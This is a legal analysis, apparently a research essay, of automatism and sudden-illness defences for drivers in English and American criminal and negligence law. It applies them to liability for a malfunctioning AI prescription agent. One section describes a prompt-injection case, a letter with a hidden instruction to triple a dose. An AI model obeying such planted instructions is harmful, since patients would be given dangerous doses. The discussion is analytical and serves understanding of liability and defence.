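Ten years later, the Court of Appeal took a more lenient view in *R v Bailey* (1983). John Bailey, a diabetic, told a man called Harrison that he felt unwell and asked for sugar and water. About ten minutes later he hit Harrison with an iron bar, causing a wound that needed ten stitches. The trial judge ruled that Bailey could not rely on automatism he had brought on himself. The appeal judges held that this was wrong but upheld the conviction.

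According to the Law Commission, automatism that the accused brought on himself can still excuse him from a crime that requires intention. For a crime that requires only recklessness, the court asks whether he actually knew that he might lose control. With alcohol and dangerous drugs, courts presume that he knew. The judges in Bailey's case thought it was not common knowledge, "even among diabetics", that missing food after insulin could cause such a loss of control. The Commission suspects that diabetics generally know this now.

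### *People v. Decina*

The best-known American case on prior fault is *People v. Decina*, which New York's highest court decided in 1956. Open Casebook's *Actus Reus* reprints the opinions. On 14 March 1955, Emil Decina was driving through Buffalo when his car swerved across the road, mounted the pavement at an estimated 50 or 60 miles an hour and hit a group of schoolgirls from behind. Four of them died. The car then crashed through the wall of a grocery store. Decina told an injured customer that he had blacked out.

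That evening he gave a hospital doctor his medical history. Surgeons had drained an abscess on his brain in 1946, and scar tissue later caused convulsions. From 1950 to 1954 he had 10 or 20 seizures a year in which his right hand jumped but he stayed conscious. In 1954 he also had four or five in which he lost consciousness, the last six months before the crash. He was taking medication every day. On the day of the crash his hand had started to jerk, and he was trying to steer to the kerb when he passed out.

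Prosecutors charged Decina under a statute that made it a crime to kill someone by driving in "a reckless or culpably negligent manner". One jury could not agree, and a second convicted him. On appeal he argued that the indictment described no crime, because he had been unconscious when the car hit the girls. McCurn, the presiding judge of the intermediate appeal court, replied that a driver need not be conscious at that moment to commit the crime if he knew of a condition that would deprive him of control and could foresee that it was likely to occur.

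The Court of Appeals agreed, four to three. Decina knew that he could have a seizure at any time and that an uncontrolled car could kill, and the majority wrote that he "deliberately took a chance" by driving anyway. They compared him to a man who drinks hoping it will not affect his driving. A driver who had a heart attack without warning would be in an altogether different position.

This reasoning also fits the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes, which requires conduct that "includes a voluntary act", so the last movement before the harm does not have to be voluntary. Decina chose to start driving, and that was part of his conduct.

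The courts nevertheless overturned Decina's conviction and ordered a new trial, because the trial judge should have kept the jury from hearing what he had told the doctor. That conversation was confidential, even though a police guard was standing in the doorway. According to McCurn, the evidence that Decina knew of his condition "rests entirely" on the doctor's testimony. The indictment stood, but prosecutors would have needed another way to prove what he knew.

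### The dissent and *People v. Eckert*

Judge Desmond, dissenting, thought it contradictory to say that an unconscious man was driving recklessly. The majority had a good answer, which was that he had been reckless in starting to drive. But Desmond pointed out that by this reasoning, a driver prone to blackouts commits a crime every time he gets behind the wheel, "accident or no accident". He listed diabetes, heart trouble, fits of sneezing and a knee that locks, and asked how many of New York's five million licensed drivers the ruling would cover.

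He also rejected the comparison with drinking, because a drunk driver is already impaired, whereas a seizure is only a future possibility. He thought the state might need new licensing rules, but that prosecutions could not substitute for them. The majority replied that a licence does not guarantee that its holder will stay fit to drive.

The court partly answered Desmond in *People v. Eckert*, decided at the same time. Prosecutors accused Eckert of killing Dorothy Ann Sager when he had a seizure at the wheel. In a signed statement, he said he had suffered dizzy spells and occasional blackouts for 15 years. They usually lasted seconds and could come daily for a few days, then stop for weeks. The grand jury should not have heard that his doctor had warned him not to drive, but the court upheld the indictment because the statement was enough to show that he knew about his condition.

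Judge Burke wrote that prosecutors must show more than that a driver blacked out and killed someone. The driver must know that his conduct is highly dangerous, or know facts that would make the danger plain to a reasonable person. The conduct must also involve "a reasonable probability of serious bodily harm or death". A driver who knows those facts cannot defend himself by saying that he felt safe, even if his confidence came from "unexpectedly favorable results of previous conduct of the same sort", such as years of uneventful trips.

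What counts as a reasonable probability is unclear when the event is rare. Suppose that Decina had five seizures a year in which he lost consciousness, that they struck at random times, and that he drove for an hour a day. The chance of a seizure in any one hour at the wheel would be about 1 in 1,750, but the chance of at least one while driving in a year would be about 19%. Burke left open whether a court should consider the single trip or the whole year. On the same assumptions, somebody with one such seizure every ten years would face a risk of about 1 in 88,000 per hour of driving, and it is unclear from either opinion whether driving would be a crime for that person.

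### How specific the earlier knowledge must be

A previous crash is probably the clearest warning a driver can have. In *People v Unger* (Barrett, 2017), Howard Unger's car had struck and killed three pedestrians in the Bronx. According to the evidence before the grand jury, Unger had a seizure and had not taken his epilepsy medication that day. He had also crashed in 2011 and been treated for a seizure. Barrett held that this evidence was enough to support manslaughter charges, which require that the accused was aware of a substantial risk and consciously disregarded it. The ruling did not decide whether Unger was guilty.

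English courts have been less consistent. In *R v Marison* (1997), the defence failed because the driver had had an accident with low blood sugar three months earlier. But in *R v Gilbert* (2006), a judge directed the acquittal of a diabetic driver who had suffered three earlier attacks without warning and had not followed advice to check her blood sugar before driving. The majority in *Decina* would probably have let a jury decide her case.

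None of these drivers could have known which trip would end in a crash, and no court required that. Decina needed to know only that he might lose consciousness and that this would be dangerous in a moving car. Bailey's case required more, because a diabetic may know that missing a meal can make him pass out without knowing that it could make him violent. The accused must therefore have known of a risk of the kind of harm that followed. For drivers this condition is easy to meet, since almost any loss of control at the wheel can kill.

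Courts also differ on whose view of the danger counts. Under *Quick*, a person can be at fault for a loss of control that he never considered but should have foreseen. *Bailey* protects someone who honestly did not see the risk, unless it was common knowledge. Burke's test lies between them, requiring that the accused know the relevant facts but judging the danger as a reasonable person would see it. That seems the fairest approach, because a driver who knows he has blackouts cannot avoid blame by refusing to think about the danger.

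### Blame for the choice and blame for the result

If Decina had reached home safely on 14 March, probably no one would have prosecuted him, though his decision to drive would have been just as bad. The four deaths made his conduct a far more serious matter, but it was luck that determined whether he had a seizure during that trip.

In driving cases, the earlier choice is at least part of the crime itself. The New York statute punished culpable driving that kills, and Decina chose to drive. Skipping a meal is not part of an assault, so in a case like Bailey's the court has to base blame for the blow on the earlier decision not to eat. The rule about intention limits how far it can do this. A man who knowingly risked losing control may be guilty of a crime of recklessness, but not of one that requires intent to wound, because he had no such intent when he missed lunch.

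Otherwise courts adjust for blame through the choice of charge and the sentence, with uneven results. Barrett cites a New York sanitation driver who skipped his medication, had a seizure and killed two people. The appeal court upheld his manslaughter conviction but did not think he had shown "depraved indifference", a graver form of fault. Barrett also cites a California case in which the appeal court upheld the murder conviction of a driver who killed one person during a seizure. His earlier crashes helped show that he knew he was unfit to drive.

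When sentencing a driver, English judges can take account of what the driver knew. The LCCSA's *R v Trevor Norman Clarke* (2009), a case note from a London solicitors' association, describes a diabetic who killed a pedestrian after his blood sugar fell while he was driving. He had not noticed the attack coming on. The Court of Appeal held that this put his offence well below the usual sentencing range for people who drive while aware of a serious medical impairment. Civil courts cannot adjust compensation in a comparable way, because a driver who is liable normally has to pay for the whole injury, however slight the carelessness.

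## How negligence law treats drivers who suddenly fall ill

In England and most of the United States, liability depends on fault, so a driver who falls ill without warning is not liable for the resulting crash. This rule of sudden incapacity is the civil counterpart of automatism, but English judges apply it more generously, letting a driver rely on it even if he kept some control of the car.

### Drivers who keep partial control

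English judges did not always excuse drivers who were unaware that they were unfit to drive. In *Roberts v Ramsbottom* (1980), a motorist was having a stroke as he drove and did not realise that he was unfit. The judge adopted a test for civil claims similar to the one used in criminal cases on automatism. A driver would escape liability if his actions were wholly beyond his control, most obviously if he suddenly fell unconscious. But a driver who kept "some control, albeit imperfect control" and drove below the required standard would still be liable. Ramsbottom lost because he had kept some control.

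In 1997 the Court of Appeal doubted this approach. Terence Tarleton, a lorry driver for Weetabix, failed to take a bend and crashed into the Mansfields' shop. He did not know that he had a malignant insulinoma, a tumour that makes the body produce too much insulin, and his blood sugar had fallen too low for his brain to work properly. According to the case summary *Mansfield and Another v Weetabix Limited and Another*, the judges saw no reason in principle why a driver should be liable merely because his incapacity came on gradually, provided he was unaware of it.

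In *Mansfield v Weetabix* (e-lawresources), Lord Justice Leggatt asked what the law could expect of a competent driver who had no idea that he might be ill. A healthy driver would have taken the bend, so comparing Tarleton with one would have made him liable whatever he knew or did. Leggatt said this would be strict liability, which is not the law.

The Court of Appeal also declined to follow the 1993 criminal ruling on "driving without awareness", which allows automatism only after a total loss of control. A criminal court could therefore in principle convict a driver like Tarleton of careless driving, because he still had some control, even though the civil court held that Tarleton owed his victims nothing. This is odd because criminal law normally demands more blame than civil law.

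Tarleton had already been involved in two minor incidents that day, which would have given a healthy driver good reason to stop and ask what was wrong. They did not make him liable, because he was still unaware that he was ill, and low blood sugar was impairing his ability to notice. That seems fair to him, but it has the uncomfortable consequence that a run of mistakes may count for less if the illness has also damaged the driver's judgment. A driver who recovered fully between incidents and had a clear hour to think about them would probably be in a weaker position. Ramsbottom might also have lost under the newer rule if he should have realised that he was unfit to drive.

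### *Dunnage v Randall*

In 2015 the Court of Appeal limited this defence to people whose illness removes their responsibility entirely. Someone whose illness merely impairs him must still take reasonable care. The case concerned a man named Randall, who had florid paranoid schizophrenia and did not know it. During an argument at his nephew's home, he poured petrol over himself and set it alight. He died, and the nephew suffered serious burns while trying to stop him. The nephew claimed damages under Randall's household insurance policy. According to the New Law Journal's *Negligence* (2015), the trial judge rejected the claim because Randall had not acted voluntarily, but the Court of Appeal allowed it because the judges thought his mind had still directed his actions.

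Pullar (2019) argues that this decision is hard to reconcile with Tarleton's case. Tarleton could not drive safely because of low blood sugar, and Randall's delusions left him unable to choose any safer course. Neither man could be blamed for his condition. The judges denied that they were treating mental illness differently from physical illness, but Pullar thinks that is the only real difference between the cases. He wants Parliament to let judges excuse certain mentally ill defendants.

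He has a point, because if Tarleton kept some control of his lorry, his illness did not clearly eliminate his responsibility either. Pointing out that Randall's insurer could afford to pay doesn't help, because the Mansfields were suing Weetabix and not Tarleton personally. The safest reading is probably that unawareness excuses a driver whose body or brain fails, but not a person who acts intentionally for reasons produced by illness.

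### *Hammontree v. Jenner*

Unlike Tarleton, who had no idea that he was ill, Thomas Jenner had known about his epilepsy for years. On 25 April 1967, he had a seizure while driving home from work in California. His car went through the wall of a bicycle shop and injured Maxine Hammontree, who ran the shop with her husband. Jenner remembered nothing between leaving a stop light and people taking him out of the car.

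The California Court of Appeal's *Hammontree v. Jenner* (1971) describes the medical history of Jenner, a driver with epilepsy who crashed during a seizure. He had a seizure while fishing in 1952 and another in 1953. From 1955 he regularly took a drug that controlled the condition, and there was no evidence of another seizure until the crash, 14 years after the last one. He saw his doctor every six months at first and later once a year. The Department of Motor Vehicles knew about his epilepsy and put him on probation, which required the doctor to report on his condition every six months, and from 1960 every year. The doctor believed it was safe for him to drive.

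The Hammontrees withdrew their negligence claim during the trial. They asked the judge to tell the jury that a driver who loses control through a seizure must pay for the damage even if he had no warning. The judge refused and instructed the jury on negligence, and the jury found for Jenner.

On appeal, the Hammontrees compared Jenner with manufacturers, who are strictly liable for defective products. They argued that only a driver who knows he may black out can anticipate the danger. Justice Lillie found "some degree of logic" in this but rejected it. She reasoned that manufacturers are in the business of selling goods to the public, and that the business should bear the cost of injuries caused by its defective goods. This reasoning hardly applies to a man driving home from work, and Lillie did not think his insurer's ability to pay was enough to justify strict liability. She also feared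 that a new rule would confuse the settlement of claims unless it came with detailed provisions, which she thought only the legislature could write. Finally, the jury instruction the Hammontrees wanted would have covered even a driver who had never been ill.

The case supports drivers with known conditions less than it may appear to. The appeal judges did not have to decide whether Jenner had been careful, because the Hammontrees had given up that argument. Their lawyers also waived their speeches to the jury, so only the defence argued the case. A more determined lawyer might have asked how likely another seizure was, and whether Jenner or his doctor had ever tried to find out. In 1948, the Wisconsin Supreme Court had held an epileptic driver negligent because he knew he was likely to have a seizure. Jenner's 14 years without a seizure probably explain the different result, but neither court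 said how unlikely a seizure must be for driving not to be negligent.

### The American defence

American courts call the defence "sudden medical emergency", "blackout", "sudden incapacitation" or even "act of God". Anderson (2011), in *Collision of Negligence Theory*, lists cases on it from 36 states and the District of Columbia. The details vary, but a Florida decision she quotes gives four elements that the driver must prove:

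- He lost consciousness or capacity.
- This happened before the driving that would otherwise count as negligent.
- The loss was sudden.
- He did not foresee it, and could not reasonably have foreseen it.

The order of events matters because a driver who runs a red light and then has a heart attack was already driving carelessly. The cause of the incapacity also matters. In a Kentucky case, a lorry driver choked on his coffee, passed out and crashed. The court refused him the defence because it considered him negligent in how he drank the coffee.

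Lawyers also speak of a "sudden emergency" when a fully conscious driver has to react at once to something like a child running into the road. A court then asks what a reasonable person would have done in those few seconds. A driver who blacks out makes no decision in that time, so a court has to look at what he knew beforehand. Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Sudden Medical Emergencies While Driving in All 50 States* covers both kinds of case in one chart and records that Colorado abolished its sudden-emergency doctrine in 2013. That change need not affect a driver who faints.

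Courts worry about drivers who invent a blackout. Mississippi judges have warned of the "easy simulation of fainting" and expect the driver to present all the evidence he has. Louisiana requires the driver to prove the defence of sudden illness by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual balance of probabilities. Delaware puts the burden on the driver once the victim has made an initial case, while Virginia leaves the burden of proving negligence on the victim throughout.

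The suspicion is understandable, because a real blackout may leave no trace. Kirchner (1967), in *Sudden Illness as a Defense in Auto Accidents*, explains that a brief drop in blood supply to the brain can incapacitate a driver completely, and that he may then recover with no sign that it happened. Panish and Rudorfer (2016), in *The medical-emergency defense*, write from the victims' side, as lawyers who have handled many of these claims. In their experience, doctors who record a loss of consciousness almost always admit under questioning that they have only the driver's word for it. Other evidence can help either side. In a New Hampshire case, good weather, a clear road and the absence of any braking or swerving counted as signs of a blackout, while a car's black box may show that the driver had time to stop.

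### Forewarning

In most of these cases, liability depends on whether the driver had *forewarning* of the illness. In the best-known example, Erma Veith was driving home in Wisconsin on 28 January 1966 when she had a delusion that God had taken hold of the steering wheel. When she saw Phillip Breunig's truck coming, she accelerated, believing that her car would take off because Batman could fly, and hit the truck.

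In *Breunig v. American Family Ins. Co.* (1970), the Wisconsin Supreme Court agreed that a sudden delusion could excuse a driver just as a heart attack could. The delusion must have prevented the driver from understanding her duty to drive carefully or from controlling the car, and she must have had no warning that such an illness might strike. The driver's psychiatrist testified that she had no warning. But she had a recent history of visions, according to StudyBuddy Pro's *Breunig v. American Family Insurance Company*, and the jury concluded that she had known enough to stay off the road, so the plaintiff kept his $7,000 award.

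Nobody showed that Veith had believed before the crash that her car could fly. The court asked only whether she had had warning of that type of illness. Criminal courts take a similar approach to drivers like Decina, who, to be convicted, had to know that he might black out but not when. The test still left the jury a good deal of discretion. Having visions at home differs from losing touch with reality at the wheel, and another jury might have accepted the psychiatrist's evidence.

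Cases in which the driver falls asleep are easier to decide. The same court had already held in 1962 that a driver who falls asleep is negligent as a matter of law, reasoning that drowsiness always gives a conscious warning. A driver with epilepsy may also feel a seizure coming, but Kirchner explains that this warning is useless because the convulsions follow almost at once. A warning is therefore relevant only if it comes early enough for the driver to act on it.

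For other illnesses, courts look at the driver's history. Anderson describes *Cruz v. United States*, a 1997 case in Hawaii about a truck driver whose heart condition made him lose consciousness. The judge there listed the facts that courts generally consider:

- what the driver knew about the condition, and whether he had seen a doctor about it
- whether he took the medicine that the doctor prescribed
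- how many earlier episodes there had been, how long they lasted, how recent they were, and whether any had happened while he was driving
- what the doctor told him about driving, and what medical experts think he could have foreseen

Jenner would have done well on nearly all of these points. However, the list has no scores or weights, so it cannot settle the case of a driver who followed all medical advice but had two blackouts last year.

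A driver may even be liable for a condition that no doctor had found. On 3 January 2018 Edward Laidley, who drove a parts truck for Colonial, a Massachusetts car dealer, lost consciousness and hit the back of a bus. Doctors diagnosed him with severe sleep apnoea only after the crash. Laidley said no doctor had ever told him not to drive and that he had never had a medical problem while driving. The trial judge accepted that the emergency was unforeseeable and dismissed the bus driver's claim without a full trial.

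In 2023 the state's Appeals Court sent the case back, as Carrier Management reported. A doctor for the bus driver had inferred from the diagnosis that Laidley would very probably have felt drowsy that day and should have stopped, because untreated sleep apnoea causes excessive daytime sleepiness. Laidley remembered nothing of the crash or of the two to three weeks before it, so he could not effectively contradict this. The judges held that a jury could find him negligent even if he did not know why he was so tired, but they did not decide whether he was negligent. The law treats a driver as knowing what he would have noticed with reasonable care (his *constructive knowledge*), and here an expert could reconstruct what Laidley would have noticed from medical evidence gathered after the crash.

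### Victims who bear the loss

When the defence succeeds, someone like Maxine Hammontree bears the loss from an injury she did nothing to cause. The Wisconsin judges in Breunig's case mentioned an old argument that when one of two innocent people must bear a loss, it should be the one who caused it. They listed this among the reasons courts had made permanently insane people pay for the harm they did. Courts also wanted to encourage relatives to restrain insane family members and to discourage people from faking insanity.

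Panish and Rudorfer make a modern version of the complaint, arguing that the defence arbitrarily makes victims pay. They also say that numerous jurisdictions have found the defence inconsistent with comparative fault, a system in which each party bears the loss in proportion to its blame. This second argument is not convincing, because a driver who bears no blame would owe the victim nothing under comparative fault either.

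Insurance gives the victims a better argument. English law holds a learner driver to the standard of an experienced one, however hard she tries. Lord Denning defended this rule in 1971, arguing that the learner was not morally at fault but should bear the risk because she was insured. The same argument could apply to Tarleton. But liability insurance pays only if the insured person is liable, so a court that excuses a driver also excuses his insurer. Drivers as a group could cover the cost of rare crashes caused by sudden illness through slightly higher premiums, while a shopkeeper whose shop is hit may have no insurance.

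Judges have mostly left compensation without fault to legislators. In a 1975 case, the House of Lords heard that the facts were severely distressing and that they called for "automatic compensation regardless of any question of fault", but no such scheme existed. Justice Lillie likewise left any new system to California's legislature. That seems right as far as negligence is concerned, because the victims have a strong case for insurance that pays without fault but little basis for calling a blameless driver careless.

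### When an employer answers for a driver's illness

Many drivers who fall ill are at work, and the victim will usually prefer to sue the employer, which has more money. The employer is vicariously liable for the driver's carelessness and can also be liable for its own, for instance if it hired the driver without checking whether he was fit to drive.

An employer is vicariously liable only if its driver was at fault. The Court of Appeal decided that Tarleton had not been negligent, so Weetabix was not liable. The Massachusetts trial judge applied the same reasoning to Colonial. By that reasoning, the vicarious claim against Colonial should have been reinstated when the Appeals Court held that a jury might find Laidley negligent. Carrier Management reports that the court nevertheless upheld the ruling in Colonial's favour on both vicarious and direct liability. But the only reason given in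 the report is Colonial's screening of drivers, which explains only the ruling on direct liability. The report is therefore poor authority for the view that an employer is not liable when its driver was careless.

The ruling on screening is more useful. Colonial had asked only that its parts drivers have "a clean driving record", but the bus driver still lost this part of his claim because he had no evidence that more thorough screening would have shown Laidley to be unfit. Nobody had diagnosed Laidley's sleep apnoea, so there may have been nothing in his records to find.

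Panish and Rudorfer go further. When a human-resources manager says that privacy law prevented the company from asking about a driver's health, they respond that American disability rules let employers ask about conditions that could endanger others, and that a company is negligent if it does not know this. Ignorance of those rules may well be careless, but the Massachusetts decision suggests that it matters only if the driver had something to disclose. An employer whose driver had already blacked out twice in the company car park would be in a different position, because it would have had information about the driver's health without asking.

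### How much risk licensing authorities accept

A court decides after a crash whether a driver should have been on the road, but licensing authorities must decide beforehand for large numbers of people. American states require drivers with epilepsy to go without a seizure for between three and twelve months, according to Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer, who add that nobody knows the best period.

A seizure-free period is, by itself, weak evidence about one driver's risk. If seizures occur at random and at a steady average rate, a year without one rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about three a year. The rule makes sense mainly because doctors also know how other patients with the same condition and treatment have fared.

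The Canadian Cardiovascular Society, a professional body of heart specialists, uses a formula that turns medical evidence of this kind into a yearly risk to other people:

risk of harm = TD × V × SCI × Ac

TD is the share of time the person spends driving. The society uses 0.25 for a commercial driver (six hours a day) and 0.04 for a private driver (about one hour). V is the vehicle factor, 1 for a heavy lorry and 0.28 for a car, since a lorry out of control does more damage. SCI is the chance that the person suffers a sudden cardiac incapacity within a year. Ac is the chance that an incapacity at the wheel leads to a crash that kills or injures someone, which the society puts at 0.02. The society accepts a yearly risk of harm of up to 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000.

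Suppose that a heart patient has a 5% chance of losing consciousness in the next year and wants to know what he may drive.

| | Lorry driver | Private driver |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time driving (TD) | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Vehicle factor (V) | 1 | 0.28 |
| Yearly chance of incapacity (SCI) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Chance that it injures someone (Ac) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Risk of harm a year | 0.00025, or 1 in 4,000 | 0.0000112, or about 1 in 89,000 |
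| Highest SCI within the limit | 1% | about 22% |

He would exceed the limit five times over as a lorry driver but be well within it in his own car. His heart is the same in both cases, but he would spend about six times as long at the wheel of the lorry, and the vehicle factor for a lorry is nearly four times that for a car.

The numbers are rough because the formula assumes that an attack is no more likely at the wheel than at any other time, and it uses a single 2% figure for every kind of road. The society based the limit on what Canada already seemed to tolerate, a lorry driver with a 1% yearly chance of incapacity, and calculated the risk of harm that this implied. It did not derive the limit from a theory of acceptable risk. The formula measures risk over a whole year of driving, whereas Judge Burke in *Eckert* left open whether a court should look at the year or the single trip.

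If the same limit applied to epilepsy, Jenner would be a borderline case on his driving record alone. Fourteen years without a seizure show, with 95% confidence, only that his yearly chance of having one was below about 19%, just under the 22% allowed for a private driver. To show in the same way that he met the 1% limit for lorries, he would have needed about 300 years without a seizure. No individual can prove such a low risk from his own history, so a commercial driver's fitness has to be judged largely from studies of other patients.

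A limit of 1 in 20,000 still allows some injuries and deaths. If 100,000 lorry drivers each have a 1% annual chance of incapacity, about 1,000 will be incapacitated, 250 of them at the wheel, and around five will have a crash that injures or kills someone. When the authority issues the licences, it can predict roughly how many such crashes there will be, but not which drivers will have them. A driver who took his medicine, reported his condition and stayed within the limit would have a good defence to a negligence claim, so the people he injured might well recover nothing from him.

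## What carries over from impaired people to AI systems

Thomas Jenner both decided to drive and had the seizure. In the cases about sick or sleeping drivers, the person who loses control is also the person who decided to drive, so a court that excuses the loss of control can still hold that person responsible for the earlier decision. In the prescription example, the agent approves the dangerous dose, but the developer chose to release the agent and the clinic chose to use it. A court applying the driver cases must first decide whom to treat as the driver.

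### Who takes the driver's place

An AI system cannot be the agent held responsible for the harm. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) reports that the law treats AI systems as objects, which have no rights or duties, wherever it has addressed the question. When an object does harm, courts usually look for a person behind it, such as the owner of a dog or the maker of a machine. If they find nobody, they treat the harm as an act of God.

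An AI system cannot be charged with a crime, so the defence of automatism is of no use to it. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, adds that in law an AI agent has neither the capacity to act nor a guilty mind. No court appears to have applied automatism to an AI system, but this is weak evidence of what judges think because, as Whittaker notes, very few AI liability cases of any kind have reached them.

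The developer and the clinic could not use the defence either. The developer's staff were conscious and acting voluntarily when they approved the release, as were the clinic's managers when they signed the contract. Any excuse therefore has to rest on what they knew and how careful they were.

### The Taskforce's legal statement

Because there are so few judgments to follow, English courts may well start from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement on AI harms, published on 7 July 2026, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of the most senior judges in England and Wales, chairs the Taskforce, and the Ministry of Justice supports the project. The statement is not binding. However, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, English judges have adopted the Taskforce's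 earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, so this one is probably a good guide to how they would reason. It covers only private law, so it doesn't help with automatism.

The UKJT's statement defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous". SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) lists the three features that the drafters think cause legal uncertainty: outputs that are hard to predict from inputs, opaque reasoning, and users' limited control over the result. An episode of malfunction usually involves all three. Mishcon de Reya's *AI & liability* (2026) explains that English private law has only ever dealt with autonomy in humans, and has attached liability to the voluntary acts of a person or their human agent.

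In the drafters' view, an AI system cannot be liable and nobody can be vicariously liable for it. That leaves the patient worse off than the Mansfields, whose shop Tarleton's lorry hit. Tarleton's employer, Weetabix, escaped liability only because the court found that he had not been careless. A clinic that uses an AI agent escapes vicarious liability without any inquiry into carelessness, because there is no employee whose conduct a court could examine. If a nurse had carelessly renewed the same prescription, the clinic would have had to pay.

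### Treating the agent's acts as the company's

Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, thinks this difference gives companies a reason to replace people with software even when the software is no better. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, and prosecutors did not charge Uber. Diamantis (2021) argues in *Algorithms Acting Badly* that they could have treated the company as the driver. A corporation has no body, so the law already counts what its employees do as its own acts. He would also count what an algorithm does as a company's act if the company substantially controls the algorithm and substantially benefits from it. Uber designed, monitored and modified its cars' software, and could override it or shut it down.

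The developer of the prescription agent would easily meet this test. The clinic benefits from the agent but may be unable to change how it works. Diamantis considers a similar problem in the case of Wanda Holbrook, a car plant worker killed by a robot at work in 2015. Her employer benefited from the robot but may not have designed it or been able to modify or stop it. If so, the robot's act would not count as the employer's. The employer might still be liable if a human employee carelessly authorised a robot that the company could not modify or stop.

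Under this theory, a company has acted but is not necessarily at fault. Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, adds a test of fault. An AI system would be negligent if it caused injuries at a higher rate than the combined rate for all the humans and AI systems doing the same activity.

Suppose that doctors and the agent each handle 2 million renewals a year, and that doctors make one dangerous approval in every 20,000. Assume for simplicity that every dangerous approval injures the patient. The doctors injure 100 people a year and the agent 20, so the combined rate is 3 in 100,000. The agent's rate is lower, at 1 in 100,000, so it counts as reasonable and its 20 victims get no compensation. Now suppose that a rival agent with half the original agent's error rate takes over all the doctors' work. The combined rate falls to 0.75 in 100,000, which is below the original agent's rate. The original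 agent now counts as negligent, and its developer owes compensation to all 20 of its victims each year, although the agent itself has not changed.

In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*, Diamantis agrees that there would be no liability even if a self-driving car malfunctioned and killed someone, provided that the AI caused fewer accidents than the current baseline. By that test, the robotaxi company Waymo would probably owe nothing for its cars' malfunctions. Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* cites company figures showing 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human benchmarks over more than 220 million driverless miles.

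The test suits intermittent failures in one respect, because the victim would not have to explain why the agent failed on a particular day. But it differs greatly from the driver cases. No court asked whether Decina's record was better than the average motorist's. The average is also a low standard because, as Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* points out, it includes people who are drunk or texting. More seriously, the test ignores easy precautions. Suppose the developer knew that the agent failed on one pair of medicines and could have blocked that pair in an afternoon. If the agent's overall failure rate were low enough, the developer would still not be liable. Ordinary negligence law would rightly find that developer careless.

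### The earlier choice

The practice of looking back to an earlier choice carries over best from the driver cases. Just as the judges asked what Decina knew when he set out, a court can ask what the developer knew when it released the agent, and what the clinic knew when it stopped having a pharmacist check each order. In its draft, the Taskforce took a similar approach to false statements by chatbots. According to Mishcon de Reya, it expected any negligence to lie in human decisions about design, testing and deployment.

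A developer can also revisit the earlier choice for longer than Decina could. Decina could do nothing once he had passed out, but a developer can keep monitoring the agent and can change or withdraw it at any time while it is in service. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* highlights as surprising the Taskforce's view that issuing software updates could support imposing a duty of care on an application's developer.

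Tarleton's excuse, that his illness kept him from seeing what his earlier mishaps meant, is also much weaker for a company. A malfunction in an AI agent doesn't impair the judgment of the people who supervise it. If the agent makes two odd but harmless errors in a morning, the developer's engineers can think about them as clearly as usual.

The analogy is weaker where responsibility depends on what someone knew. A driver usually knows his own medical history, but knowledge about an AI system may be divided among several parties. A clinic may know about a near miss, the developer about a worrying test result, and the supplier of the underlying model about a recent change, and each may have too little information to see the danger.

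### Total and partial control

The criminal rule that automatism requires a total loss of control is much harder to apply to AI. During an episode, the prescription agent may find the right patient, choose the right medicine and fill in the rest of the form correctly, but get the dose wrong. Under the reasoning in *Broome v Perkins*, the correct steps would show that it had kept some control.

But the comparison doesn't help assign responsibility, because the rule for drivers assumes a person who could have used their remaining control to stop the car. The agent's correctly completed form doesn't show whether anyone at the developer or the clinic could have stopped the dose. The civil rule in Tarleton's case fits no better, because it depends on whether the driver knew he was unfit.

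The distinction is more useful for the people who supervise the agent. Giannini and Kwik (2023), in *Negligence Failures and Negligence Fixes*, argue that it is unfair to blame a supervisor who had no real power to intervene. People who passively monitor a machine become less attentive, and someone who must suddenly take over may need several seconds to understand what is happening. The problem is particularly common when a system is highly but not perfectly reliable, as any system with rare malfunctions is. A pharmacist who has to approve 300 renewals an hour has 12 seconds for each, so she may have formal control over every renewal but very little actual ability to stop a wrong one. In that case, a court should consider the responsibility of whoever set the pace.

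### Flaws in the model and hostile inputs

Criminal law distinguishes between internal and external causes. The nearest equivalent for AI is the distinction between a flaw in the model and a hostile input, such as a letter in which an attacker has hidden an instruction to triple the dose.

The Taskforce makes a similar distinction, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. It thinks a developer or deployer is unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse unless the AI was "obviously dangerous" or the company could and should have prevented the misuse. But it thinks a company whose AI causes harm autonomously is likely to avoid liability only if that kind of act was unforeseeable.

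This line depends on whether someone misused the system, which a court can often establish. Whether the cause was inside or outside the model is a much worse test, because most failures need both an internal and an external cause. The hidden instruction, for example, works only because the agent cannot reliably tell a patient's letter from an order. A doctor's innocent note reading "triple the dose if the pain returns" might have the same effect. A fault in the developer's servers is outside the model but still under the developer's control.

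The criminal courts treated internal causes differently mainly because they feared those causes would recur. With AI, external causes are often the ones likely to recur. A swarm of bees will probably never attack the same driver twice, but an attacker whose hidden instruction has worked once will reuse it, and every copy of the agent may be vulnerable. In AI cases, courts would do better to ask directly whether the failure is likely to recur and who could prevent it.

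### Reasons to expect more of AI companies

A driver's illness endangers the people near one vehicle, while a flaw in the prescription agent is present at all 400 clinics at once. The developer is therefore in a position closer to a licensing authority's than a driver's. Like the authority, the developer can predict roughly how many people will be hurt but not who, so it can hardly call any one dangerous approval a surprise. Because the clinics share the flaw, one repair can also protect them all, whereas treating one driver's epilepsy does not help other drivers who have it.

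A developer can also investigate in ways that no driver can. Jenner could never have proved from his own record that he was safe to drive a lorry, but the developer could run 300,000 test renewals and, with enough doctors to check them, have the results in a few weeks. It can also test odd inputs that have never occurred in practice, keep an exact copy of the system that failed, and go back to an earlier version. A developer's claim that it had no warning is much less convincing if it could have paid for tests that would have revealed the problem. Testing still has limits, so a developer that tested thoroughly but missed an unknown trigger should be able to say so in its defence.

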